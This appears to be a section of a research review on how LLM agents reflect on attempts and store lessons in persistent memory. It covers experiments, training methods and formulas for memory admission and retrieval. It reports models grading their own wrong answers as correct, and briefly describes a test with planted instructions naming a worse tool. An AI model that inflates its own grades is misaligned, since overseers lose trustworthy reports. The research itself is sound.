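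The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds. In each one, an agent regularly performs a task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and can use either of two tools. The tools cost the same and do the same job, but one is more reliable. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 uses, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded 202 times out of 240 and the worse one 145 times out of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. By design, the better tool in every world remains the better choice after any single further result.

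For each world, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of a previous attempt, in which the agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A model read the attempt and wrote a lesson, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then chose which tool to call first in the next attempt. It had the full log, the result of the previous attempt and one note from memory, which was either a lesson or an irrelevant fact about the task. The lesson therefore gave it no new evidence about the tools.

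Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in total. Nakayashiki had fixed and published the protocol and analysis plan in advance. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool, averaged over the eleven models.

| Previous attempt | With the lesson from that attempt | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
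| Worse tool, succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Some models might avoid a tool simply because they have just read that it failed. To allow for this, the main analysis is a difference-in-differences. It takes the effect of the failure on models that read the lesson and subtracts the effect of the same failure on models that read the irrelevant note:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

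Nakayashiki reports this as +0.112, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126. News of the failure and the lesson each had almost no effect alone. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the lesson worked through its advice or by reporting the failure a second time. Testing a note that recorded the failure without any advice would help to separate these explanations.

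Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In those logs, choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake, and the effect was +0.042. In the other half, the effect was +0.181. There, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a lasting fault, although the lesson added no evidence for this. Most of the average effect therefore comes from debatable choices rather than clear errors.

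The lessons were often sensible. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that the agent should immediately try the other tool "in the same run". On the next scheduled backup, the model applied this advice before anything had failed and started with the worse tool. This is over-generalisation, as in ScienceWorld, except that here the written lesson correctly limited when the advice applied, and the model used it outside those limits. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the problem in one of its lessons by noting that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

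Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect (+0.002, interval −0.001 to 0.005). One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instructions for failures tell the model to explain what went wrong and to prefer concrete recovery procedures. They are written as if something needs to change, even when the decision was sound. After a lucky success, the log still contains a strong reason not to use the worse tool again. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

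### How the effect varied, and two changes to the instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added three sentences instructing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was unsound. The second used the same instructions for successes and failures, and let the model write that nothing needed to change. The next table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

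| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instructions for both results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
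| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The second change altered two things at once, so either could explain its larger average benefit. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so ignoring it was always right. An agent encouraged to change nothing might also ignore the first sign that a tool has really broken, but the experiment did not measure this risk.

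The differences between models are hard to predict from the wording of their lessons. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the worse tool, even though two-thirds of the lessons it wrote after a chance failure named that tool, while Grok 4.7 chose it in about a tenth of cases even though none of its lessons named it. A model's resistance to plainly bad advice also didn't predict whether its own lessons would mislead it. In a separate condition, the note told the model to use the worse tool first and gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed, and Grok 4.7 obeyed in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Both were misled by their own lessons, so a developer who tested only with planted instructions would have missed the problem.

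Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the results do not show whether a susceptible model writes worse lessons or reads them less carefully. The experiment also tested only a choice between two tools, made after reading one lesson once. Real agents store many lessons, which might correct one another or add to the error, and they seldom have such a clear log to check a lesson against. The 11.6% figure does not estimate how often luck misleads agents in practice, because the experiment created an unlucky failure every time.

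### Training models to write better reflections

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to reflect. Researchers have no correct lessons to compare a reflection against, so they score it by what happens after the model writes it.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) uses the result of the next attempt to decide whether to reward a reflection. When a model fails, it writes a reflection and tries again. If the retry succeeds, training raises the probability of the words in the reflection. The answer earns no reward, because the researchers wanted the model to get better at reflecting in general. They tested this on function calling, where the model chooses a function and fills in its arguments, and on Countdown puzzles, where it writes an equation that uses given numbers to reach a target.

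| Model and task | Untrained, first try | Untrained, after reflection | Trained, first try | Trained, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, function calls | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calls | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

Training improved second-try accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on function calls and 16.0 on Countdown. The trained Qwen2-7B did slightly better than an untrained model ten times its size, which scored 76.6% after reflection. However, most of the improvement was already there on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. First-try accuracy rose by an average of about 7.8 and 12.3 points. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improved the models' reasoning more generally.

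Reflection also became more useful. Qwen2-7B corrected about 9% of its failures before training and 18% afterwards. The main results don't include retries without reflection, so we can't tell how many of these failures a retry alone would have corrected. The training signal has the same weakness, since a useless reflection is rewarded whenever the retry succeeds by chance. Comparing many reflections on the same failure reduces this noise. The method also needs a model with some initial ability, and Llama-3.2-3B could not learn to correct its function calls.

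*R³L* (2026) combines reflection and retrying with reinforcement learning in longer tasks. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model's retries scored higher than its first attempts 74% of the time on ALFWorld but only 37% on WebShop. The original Reflexion agent also gained much less from reflection on WebShop than on ALFWorld.

A reflection that helps an agent succeed on a retry may still be useless for any other task. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) therefore trained a reflector, a separate copy of the model, to read three or five attempts at different tasks of the same type and write new general instructions for the agent. During training, the agent repeated the same batch of tasks with the new instructions, and its average success was the reflector's reward. This reward alone could favor advice that fits only those tasks, so the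 researchers also prompted the reflector to write for future tasks and tested it on types of task it had not seen in training.

| Unseen task type | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, cool an object and place it | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| ALFWorld, place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| MiniHack, find an item and read it | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
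| MiniHack, use a wand | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

These figures are for reflectors that read three attempts at a time. MiniHack is a set of small grid-based games. Training the reflector helped on most task types, but on the cooling task the untrained reflector had already produced most of the improvement. Training added seven points there, which could be chance because results varied by about ten points between runs. The gain on placing two objects is less likely to be chance. Each reflector figure is the score of the best of ten prompts, chosen on the same tasks that produced the score, so the figures somewhat overstate both reflectors' improvement over the original instructions.

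The reflector's training sometimes carried over to a different benchmark. After training only on MiniHack with five attempts at a time, the reflector beat the untrained version on four of the six ALFWorld task types. On heating tasks, the success rate rose from 21.9% to 40.6%. With three attempts at a time, the MiniHack-trained reflector did worse than the untrained one on all six. Shalev and colleagues suspect that smaller batches contained too few successes to train on.

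Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, train the agent and use its reflections in the process. After each attempt, a reflection produces a lesson and an estimate, φ, of how much of the task the agent completed. The agent then earns an extra reward of

max(0, φ − Φ)

Here Φ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts achieved on that task. Suppose the agent finds the right product but fails to buy it, and the model, reflecting on the attempt, estimates progress at 0.6. If the best earlier success rate was 0.25, the attempt earns the difference, 0.35. Once a group of attempts has reached a 60% success rate, the same partial progress earns nothing. This gives failed attempts a graded signal, but the signal depends on the model's own estimate of progress.

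In one version of RetroAgent, the model is told whether the attempt succeeded and compares it with an earlier attempt that had the opposite result. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found invented content in 3.8% of the lessons written this way about failures, compared with 8.8% of lessons written from a single attempt. In the other version, the model predicts whether the attempt succeeded and is rewarded for correct predictions. As the formula is written, this reward is multiplied by the task reward, so the model gets nothing for correctly predicting a failure that scored zero.

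| Training method on WebShop | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 66.9% |
| With rewards added up differently over the steps | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the progress reward | 79.7% |
| The same, plus lessons but no progress reward | 78.6% |
| Both, comparing a success with a failure | 78.9% |
| Both, with rewarded self-assessment | 82.3% |

About half of the total gain came from adding up the rewards differently, a change unrelated to reflection. The progress reward and the lessons each helped, but combining them did no better than the progress reward alone until the researchers also trained self-assessment. The best version scored 95.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.3% for standard training, and 38.3% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, compared with 11.2%. But when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, training self-assessment lowered the Sokoban score from 39.1% to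 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

Without that training, the model's reflections became less accurate as the agent improved, whereas with it their accuracy dipped and then rose. Some of the rise could come from the agent succeeding more often, since a model that always predicted success would also be right more often. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent largely absorbs its lessons into its weights during training. But when they switched off its memory of lessons at test time, the best version's success rate on WebShop fell from 82.3% to 77.1%. The agent reached 74.7% without any reflection, so much of the benefit of reflection still depended on reading the stored lessons.

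## Persistent memory: what is stored, admitted and retrieved

A persistent memory bank carries lessons over to different tasks, unlike Reflexion's short list of reflections. What an agent learns while finding a museum on a map website can help it find a restaurant's zip code a week later. But each lesson has to suit tasks that had not been seen when it was written, and the system has to retrieve it for the right tasks and remove it if it turns out to be wrong.

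### Five operations on a memory bank

Memory systems differ in how they carry out five operations, and the success signal can enter at most of them.

| Operation | What happens | Where the success signal enters |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A model turns a finished attempt into text | The verdict may decide whether the model explains a success or a failure |
| Admit | A rule decides whether the text enters the bank | The simplest rule accepts text only from attempts that passed |
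| Retrieve | A program picks stored texts for a new task | Usually nowhere, because the program compares only the wording of tasks; some systems favour texts that preceded successes |
| Use | The agent acts with the texts in its prompt | Nowhere, because the attempt has no result yet |
| Revise or delete | A model or program merges, rewrites, demotes or removes texts | The verdict on a later attempt may count for or against every text the agent read |

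One verdict can affect the memory bank several times. It may determine what the model writes about an attempt and whether the bank keeps that text, then raise or lower the ratings of older lessons that the agent had in its context.

### Agent Workflow Memory: routines from successful attempts

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines, called workflows, from web tasks. A workflow has a short description of its goal and a series of steps. Each step describes the page, gives the agent's reasoning and names an action. The prompt for writing workflows specifies sequences of at least two steps that recur across tasks, with general names in place of specific values. For example, if the task was to buy dry cat food, the model should keep the steps for finding a product and replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder.

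The system can learn from solved examples or run without them. After each task, a judge of the kind Pan and colleagues designed decides whether the attempt passed. Only if it passed does the model write one or more workflows, which the program adds to the memory for that website. The agent reads all of the site's workflows on every later task there, so the system has no retrieval step. This is practical because the memory holds only about seven workflows on average.

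In one of their examples, the agent completes some early tasks on WebArena's map site that involve looking up a place. The judge passes them, and the model stores a workflow called "find a place by its name". A later task asks for a place's zip code. The agent follows the stored steps to find the place, then works out the remaining steps to get the zip code. After this attempt passes, the model stores the longer sequence as a new workflow, "get the zip code of a place", which the agent can start from the next time it needs a zip code.

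Some stored text is less general than it looks. Another map workflow, for travel times, has placeholders for the two locations but identifies the boxes to fill in by fixed numbers, such as 158 and 163. These numbers come from the page where the agent learned the routine. If the page later numbers its elements differently, the agent has to notice that the stored numbers no longer apply.

With GPT-4, the memory agent completed 35.5% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written guidance completed 23.5%, and an agent with 14 expert-written workflows completed 33.0%. The best earlier agent read each page's HTML as well as its accessibility tree, while the memory agent read only the tree. When Wang and colleagues limited the earlier agent to the tree, it completed 15.0%, 20.5 points less than the memory agent. The memory agent also took fewer steps per task, 5.9 instead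 of 7.9.

Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates and differ only in details such as a name. To test whether memories transfer between templates, Wang and colleagues kept only one task from each, which left 197 tasks. The memory agent completed 33.2% of these and the tree-only agent 20.5%, a gain of 12.7 points. Part of the larger gain on the full benchmark may therefore come from tasks that nearly repeat earlier ones, although the smaller set also gave the agent fewer attempts to learn from.

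They also tried turning workflows into functions that the agent could call as a single action. On Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores an agent's choice at each step of a recorded web task, the agent called these functions in only 18.5% of tasks. The functions can also fail because their steps are fixed. For example, typing "New York" into a flight search may bring up a list of nearby airports, and a function written in advance cannot choose from that list. A workflow in the prompt leaves the choice to the agent. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) turns successful attempts into a program that calls a model only at the steps that need one.

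### ReasoningBank: lessons from successes and failures

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argued in *ReasoningBank* that a memory built only from successes wastes useful lessons from failures. Their system writes up to three items after every attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The agent's own model judges each attempt from the task, the trajectory, the final page and the agent's answer. After a pass, the model is told to explain why the attempt worked and which strategies would transfer. After a fail, it is told to find the cause and say how to prevent it. In both cases, it is told to give advice that isn't tied to one website or request.

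The program adds every new item to the bank and never removes any. For a new task, it converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the request's meaning. It then finds the past tasks with the closest embeddings and puts their items into the agent's instructions. In the map tasks above, a request for a zip code would retrieve items from the earlier requests with the most similar wording.

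Wrong verdicts therefore affect the two systems differently. In Agent Workflow Memory, a false pass causes a routine from a failed attempt to be stored, while a false fail only prevents a routine from being stored. In ReasoningBank, both mistakes add text to the bank. After a false fail, the model looks for an error in sound work, and after a false pass, it explains the supposed success of a failed attempt.

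Ouyang and colleagues compared the two systems on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. They also tested Synapse, which shows the agent whole trajectories from past successes.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
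| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of real software issues that agents fixed, from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is less evidence that lessons carry over between websites. Only 29 WebArena tasks involve several sites, and on these the memory added one or two successes per model. The results also come from single runs. When Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with a newer model in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, neither system reliably beat an agent without memory.

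Lessons from successes accounted for most of the original gain. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 73 without memory, 87 with lessons from successes only, and 93 when lessons from failures were added. The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Giving failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because its format records what to do but not what to avoid.

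The judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping attempts. To test how much its accuracy mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with the true results and flipped a chosen share at random. The agent did about equally well when 70%, 80% or 90% of the verdicts were correct, and best when all were. But random flips probably do less harm than a real judge's mistakes. If a judge always accepts the same kind of unfinished work, the bank will fill with lessons that repeat the same mistake, whereas bad lessons from random errors are more likely to be outnumbered by sound ones.

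The system can also write better lessons by comparing attempts. In one variant, the agent makes five attempts at the same task, and the model looks for what separates the good ones from the bad before it writes any lessons. The success rate of a randomly chosen attempt on the shopping tasks rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. When the system chose the best of the five attempts, it succeeded 55.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% when the model had written lessons from each attempt separately, a difference of about five tasks.

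### Whole trajectories or condensed lessons

In the bug-fixing study described earlier, an agent that retried a failed repair did no better with a written lesson than with a shortened transcript of the failure. On WebArena, however, ReasoningBank's condensed lessons beat Synapse's full trajectories by 4 to 7 points. Synapse stored only successes. When ReasoningBank was also limited to successes, it still completed 87 of the shopping tasks to Synapse's 76, so that restriction doesn't explain the gap.

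The results probably differ because the bug-fixing agent retried the same task, whereas the WebArena agents faced new ones. Many details of an old trajectory are irrelevant to a new task, but an agent may copy them anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concrete example biases the agent towards page elements like those in the example.

They compared workflows written by a model with a simple rule that stored whole successful attempts after removing duplicates and invalid actions. On WebArena, the agent completed 35.5% of tasks with the model's workflows and 35.6% with the rule. On Mind2Web, it made the right choice in 45.1% of steps with the workflows and 43.4% with the rule. WebArena's task templates may explain why condensing the attempts did not help there, since a complete example is most useful when the next task is nearly identical.

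Adding detail to a workflow can also make it worse. When Wang and colleagues added filtered HTML to the written page descriptions, the share of correct steps with GPT-3.5 fell from 34.6% to 32.9%. The filter had removed every correct element from 47% of the pages, so the HTML sometimes contradicted the description.

### Other ways to write, retrieve and revise

Several well-known systems mainly change one of the five operations. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet change what the model writes. ExpeL draws general insights from successes and failures, while Dynamic Cheatsheet stores reusable templates for solving problems. Agentic Context Engineering focuses on revision. One model role reflects on the attempt, and another then updates a structured playbook. According to *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), the system's designers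 found that repeatedly rewriting the whole text made the memory collapse and that models tended to make it too brief.

Memento and MemRL change retrieval. Memento treats past attempts as cases to consult on a new problem. MemRL learns from the results of later attempts how useful each memory is, so a memory can rank highly because it has helped before, not only because its wording is similar.

*When Should Agents Remember?* compares some of these systems using DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. An agent with worked examples in its prompt completed 55.2% of the tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 58.9% and Agentic Context Engineering 68.2%.

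ReasoningBank only ever adds items, and *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that its store grows quickly and makes prompts much longer. The reflection-weighted system by Tang and colleagues, described in the previous section, has stricter rules for both admission and removal. A model writes a procedure only after similar steps have appeared in several separate attempts. The procedure becomes a skill that the agent can call only if the steps linked to it have a higher estimated value than other steps, and if recent evidence has not forced a major rewrite. After that, the system tracks the skill's reliability:

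η = (successful uses + 1) / (all uses + 2)

A new skill starts with a score of 1/2. After three uses, the score is 4/5 if all three succeeded and 1/5 if all three failed. The system keeps unreliable skills on probation or archives them.

A score like this has its own credit assignment problem because it credits a skill with the result of the whole attempt. A useless skill that the agent calls only on easy tasks will therefore look reliable. Tang and colleagues describe their estimate of a procedure's value as a rule of thumb, not a measure of cause and effect, for this reason. Measuring a procedure's effect requires comparing the agent's behaviour with and without it.

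### Replaying the decision behind a lesson

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, make this comparison before storing a lesson. Their system, Anchor, returns to the decision that gave rise to the lesson and checks whether the lesson would have changed it in the intended direction. The test runs as follows:

1. After an attempt, the model picks up to five important steps. It marks each as a good decision to reinforce or a bad one to correct, and writes a short hint about it.
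2. The program restores the exact prompt the agent had at that step, including its history and the list of available actions.
3. The model scores the available actions twice, once with the hint and once without. It takes no action in the environment.
4. The program stores the hint if the probabilities shift far enough and in the right direction.

The size of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, P without the hint and P′ with it:

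M = ½·D(P ‖ P̄) + ½·D(P′ ‖ P̄), with P̄ = (P + P′)/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. M is 0 bits if the hint changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no action in common. For a hint about a good decision, M must be at least 0.05 bits, and the hint must raise the probability of the original action by at least 0.04 and leave that action as the top choice. For a hint about a bad decision, M must be at least 0.12 bits, and the hint must either lower the probability of the original action by at least 0.10 or make a different action the top choice.

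Small shifts can't matter much at the decision being tested. If B is the difference in the chance of success between the best and worst available actions, Yin and colleagues prove that a hint can change the expected chance of success by at most

B·√(2 ln 2 · M)

With a shift of 0.001 bits, this is under 4 percentage points even if B is 1. Most of the 2,785 hints examined in ALFWorld had shifts close to zero, so they mostly repeated what the model would have done anyway.

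The direction of a hint's effect matters as well as its size. In one example, the agent has to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp and correctly begins by going to desk 1. Without a hint, the probability of a "go to" command is 0.835. A hint that going to desk 1 leads to the objects raises this to 0.995. A second hint, that the agent has already reached the desk and should check for the clock, lowers it to 0.148 and makes "look" the most likely command, although the agent is still in the middle of the room. The second hint has the larger effect, 0.375 bits against 0.074, but Anchor rejects it. Both hints would seem sensible to a reader who couldn't see the agent's situation.

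With the model Qwen3.5-27B, Anchor completed 96.27% of 402 ALFWorld evaluation tasks. The next best, the memory system SimpleMem, completed 92.54%, or 15 fewer tasks, and ReasoningBank completed 80.35%. The usual test set has 134 tasks, exactly a third of 402, so the evaluation may have covered the same tasks three times. In that case, Anchor's lead over SimpleMem amounts to about five distinct tasks and could be due to chance.

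Comparisons between versions of Anchor are more convincing, because they change only the admission rule.

| Rule for storing hints | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 61.2% |
| Store every hint | 73.4% |
| Require a large enough shift | 74.9% |
| Require the right direction too, good decisions only | 86.8% |
| Require the right direction too, bad decisions only | 83.8% |
| Full test, both kinds of decision | 96.3% |

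Nearly all the benefit of testing comes from checking the direction. The full test also left the bank with 41% fewer hints than storing everything.

The test does not check whether the lesson is right. The model labels steps as good or bad, and the replay checks only whether the hint moves the agent in the direction those labels imply. If the model labels a sensible action as bad, a hint that steers the agent away from that action will pass. The rule also rejects any hint about a good decision that the agent already made with a probability above 0.96, because the probability cannot rise by another 0.04. Such a hint might still have helped in a less obvious situation.

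The program also needs a fixed list of possible actions and the model's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. In ALFWorld it scores only the first token of each command, so it cannot distinguish taking an apple from taking a mug.

### Trying to refute a lesson

*When Should Agents Remember?* tests a lesson on whole tasks instead of a single decision. The model writes the lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check the result. The program temporarily adds the lesson to the agent's memory and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of cases. By default, the first set has eight tasks where the lesson should help, the second has 16 cases designed to expose it as too broad, and the third has 16 tasks that the agent can already solve.

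The program stores the lesson only if it meets three conditions:

- the average score rises by at least 0.03 on the tasks where it should help;
- the lesson fails on at most 5% of the cases designed to refute it, where failing means lowering the score or not having the expected effect;
- the average loss on tasks the agent could already solve is at most 0.01.

If a lesson helps but all its failures occur in one kind of situation, the model may narrow the conditions for using it and test it once more. Otherwise the program discards it.

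In one run, the program stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 others that had met the first condition but failed, on average, on 22.8% of the cases designed to refute them. Without the refutation cases, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

The full system completed 39.8% of WebArena tasks and 78.8% of AppWorld tasks. Replacing the tests with a language model's opinion of each lesson lowered the scores to 36.7% and 74.1%. Removing only the refutation cases lowered them less, to 37.4% and 75.8%. Running the agent with a lesson evidently reveals problems that a model misses when it only reads the lesson.

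Sixteen cases are too few to test a 5% limit on failures reliably. With one run per case, a single failure gives a rate of 6.25%, which exceeds the limit. Even a lesson with no failures in all 16 cases could have a true failure rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 cases without a failure. *When Should Agents Remember?* also gives a stricter version of the rule, based on confidence bounds, that provides a statistical guarantee but needs more cases.

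The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing one lesson on 40 cases, with and without it, takes up to 80 runs, and the model may propose three lessons after each attempt. Each case needs a reliable check of success, so the method suits a developer who has a test environment with trusted checks. It is of little use to an agent whose only feedback comes from a language-model judge.

### Evaluators that the agent designs

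Asgari and colleagues start from the case where no such check exists. In their system, SelfSuite, the agent's model reads an environment's public documents, such as an airline's policy and the list of available tools, along with three sample tasks without answers. It then designs its own evaluators, usually one to three judges with a rule for combining their scores, and this design stays fixed. One judge might check that the final booking is correct, and another that the agent followed the policy. Some judges can veto an attempt.

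After each attempt, a program looks up the relevant records, such as the booking itself, so the judges do not have to trust the agent's account. If the attempt fails, the agent gets one retry, which it submits if the retry passes or scores clearly higher than the first attempt. The system then writes lessons of two types, things to do and things to avoid. Unlike systems that use the two tests above, it admits lessons without trying them out individually. It keeps a running count of the successes and failures that follow each lesson's retrieval, and can drop a lesson with a poor record.

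Across customer-service and AppWorld tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent scored 6.0 points higher with SelfSuite than without it (95% interval: −0.3 to 12.3). In a second set of runs that removed one component at a time, removing the retry lowered the score by 7.8 points (3.5 to 12.1). Removing the memory lowered it by 6.4 points on average, but the effect varied so much that memory helped in some runs and hurt in others. The evaluators clearly helped by deciding when to retry, but the experiment did not establish whether the memory helped.

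Asgari and colleagues used an expert's grades on ten tasks to adjust which judges counted and how strict they were, which added 2.0 points (0.2 to 3.8). When they gave the same ten graded attempts to Agentic Context Engineering as its first memories, its score rose by 2.8 points, though this could be chance.

Evaluators that work well for retries may produce poor records of how well lessons work. On airline tasks, the unadjusted evaluators passed only 6% of the agent's results, although 66% were correct. This strictness did little harm to retries, because the agent kept its first answer unless the second was clearly better, and its success rate rose from 62% to 66%. But a lesson's record depends on the same verdicts, so at least nine in ten of the successful airline tasks would have counted as failures for the lessons the agent had read. A useful lesson could therefore build up almost as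 bad a record as a harmful one.

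## When the agent's own grades are stored: errors that reinforce themselves

On a single task, a false pass ends the retry loop with one wrong result. If that result is stored in a persistent memory bank as an example of good work, it can also mislead the agent on later tasks. The agent may copy the mistake, pass its own work again and store a second wrong example. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in memory banks where each entry holds a task, the agent's response and a grade. A language model, usually the agent's own, gives the grade without seeing the correct answer.

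The researchers first had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. All three rates are high, but we can't rank the models by them because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for every model.

When the questions are hard, a lenient grader fills the bank with wrong answers. In one set of 300 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 144, of which only 15 were correct. It therefore passed at least 45% of the wrong answers in this set, so the 31% figure must come from a different sample.

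### More frequent retrieval and greater trust

Asadolahi and colleagues describe a memory's influence as how often the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much weight the agent gives it after reading it. An inflated grade can raise either factor.

The first effect occurs in systems that prefer memories with high grades. One common rule makes the probability of retrieving a memory with grade Q proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a temperature. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the rule favours high grades. Suppose a bank has 20 wrong and 80 right memories and T is 0.5. With honest grades, 0 for wrong and 1 for right, each right memory is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come up as each wrong one. The wrong memories' share of retrievals is

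20 / (20 + 80·e²) ≈ 3.3%

If the grader passes everything, all 100 memories have the same grade and the wrong ones make up 20% of retrievals, about six times their share under accurate grading. When inflation raises the grades of wrong memories from 0 to b, this factor is at most e^(b/T), which is 7.4 here, and it gets closer to that limit as wrong memories become rarer.

The comparison is with a perfect grader, however. A system that ignored grades would also retrieve wrong memories 20% of the time, so full inflation only cancels the benefit of grading. The error rate rises above 20% only if wrong memories get higher grades than right ones. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.4 still helps, because it limits wrong memories to about 12% of retrievals.

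The second effect is that the agent is more likely to follow a memory marked correct, however the system retrieved it. Many systems retrieve memories by comparing only the wording of tasks, but show the agent each memory's grade. In these systems, an inflated grade doesn't change which memories are retrieved, but it makes the agent more likely to follow the wrong ones. If an agent copies from 60% of the memories marked correct and 15% of those marked wrong (invented figures), a false pass makes a wrong memory four times as likely to be copied. If the system also ranks memories by grade, the two effects multiply.

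Asadolahi and colleagues also found that when retrieval ranked memories by grade, the most inflated wrong memories were reused the most. This adds little evidence, because every wrong memory has a true value of 0. Its inflation therefore equals its grade, so ranking by grade also ranks wrong memories by inflation.

### How errors feed back into the bank

The agent's mistakes depend on its memory, and its memory depends on its mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues model this loop with two equations. Let w be the wrong share of the trusted memories, meaning those that passed. The agent's error rate rises with w:

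e = e₀ + κw

Here e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is right, and κ is how much the error rate would rise if every one were wrong. Of the agent's new attempts, a share eℓ is wrong and passes anyway, while a share (1 − e)s is right and passes. The bank stops changing when the wrong share among newly passed attempts equals the wrong share already in the bank:

w = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

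Substituting the first equation into the second gives a quadratic:

κ(s − ℓ)w² − [s − e₀(s − ℓ) − κℓ]w + e₀ℓ = 0

With e₀ = 0.3, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.4 and s = 0.9, w would be 0.12/(0.12 + 0.63), or 16%, if memory had no effect on the agent's errors. Feedback raises w to about 21.5%, the only solution between 0 and 1 of the quadratic 0.19w² − 0.598w + 0.12 = 0.

The memory bank settles within a few rounds. Starting with only correct memories, the agent fails 30% of its tasks, and 16% of the attempts the grader passes are wrong. Drawing on those memories raises the agent's error rate to 36%, so 20% of the next batch is wrong, then 21%, and the error rate settles at 38%. Six points of that eight-point rise come from the grader's leniency in the first round, and two come from the later feedback.

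A resting point is stable if a small disturbance dies away, which requires

κℓs / [s − e(s − ℓ)]² < 1

The left side is 0.27 in this example, so each round removes almost three-quarters of any disturbance.

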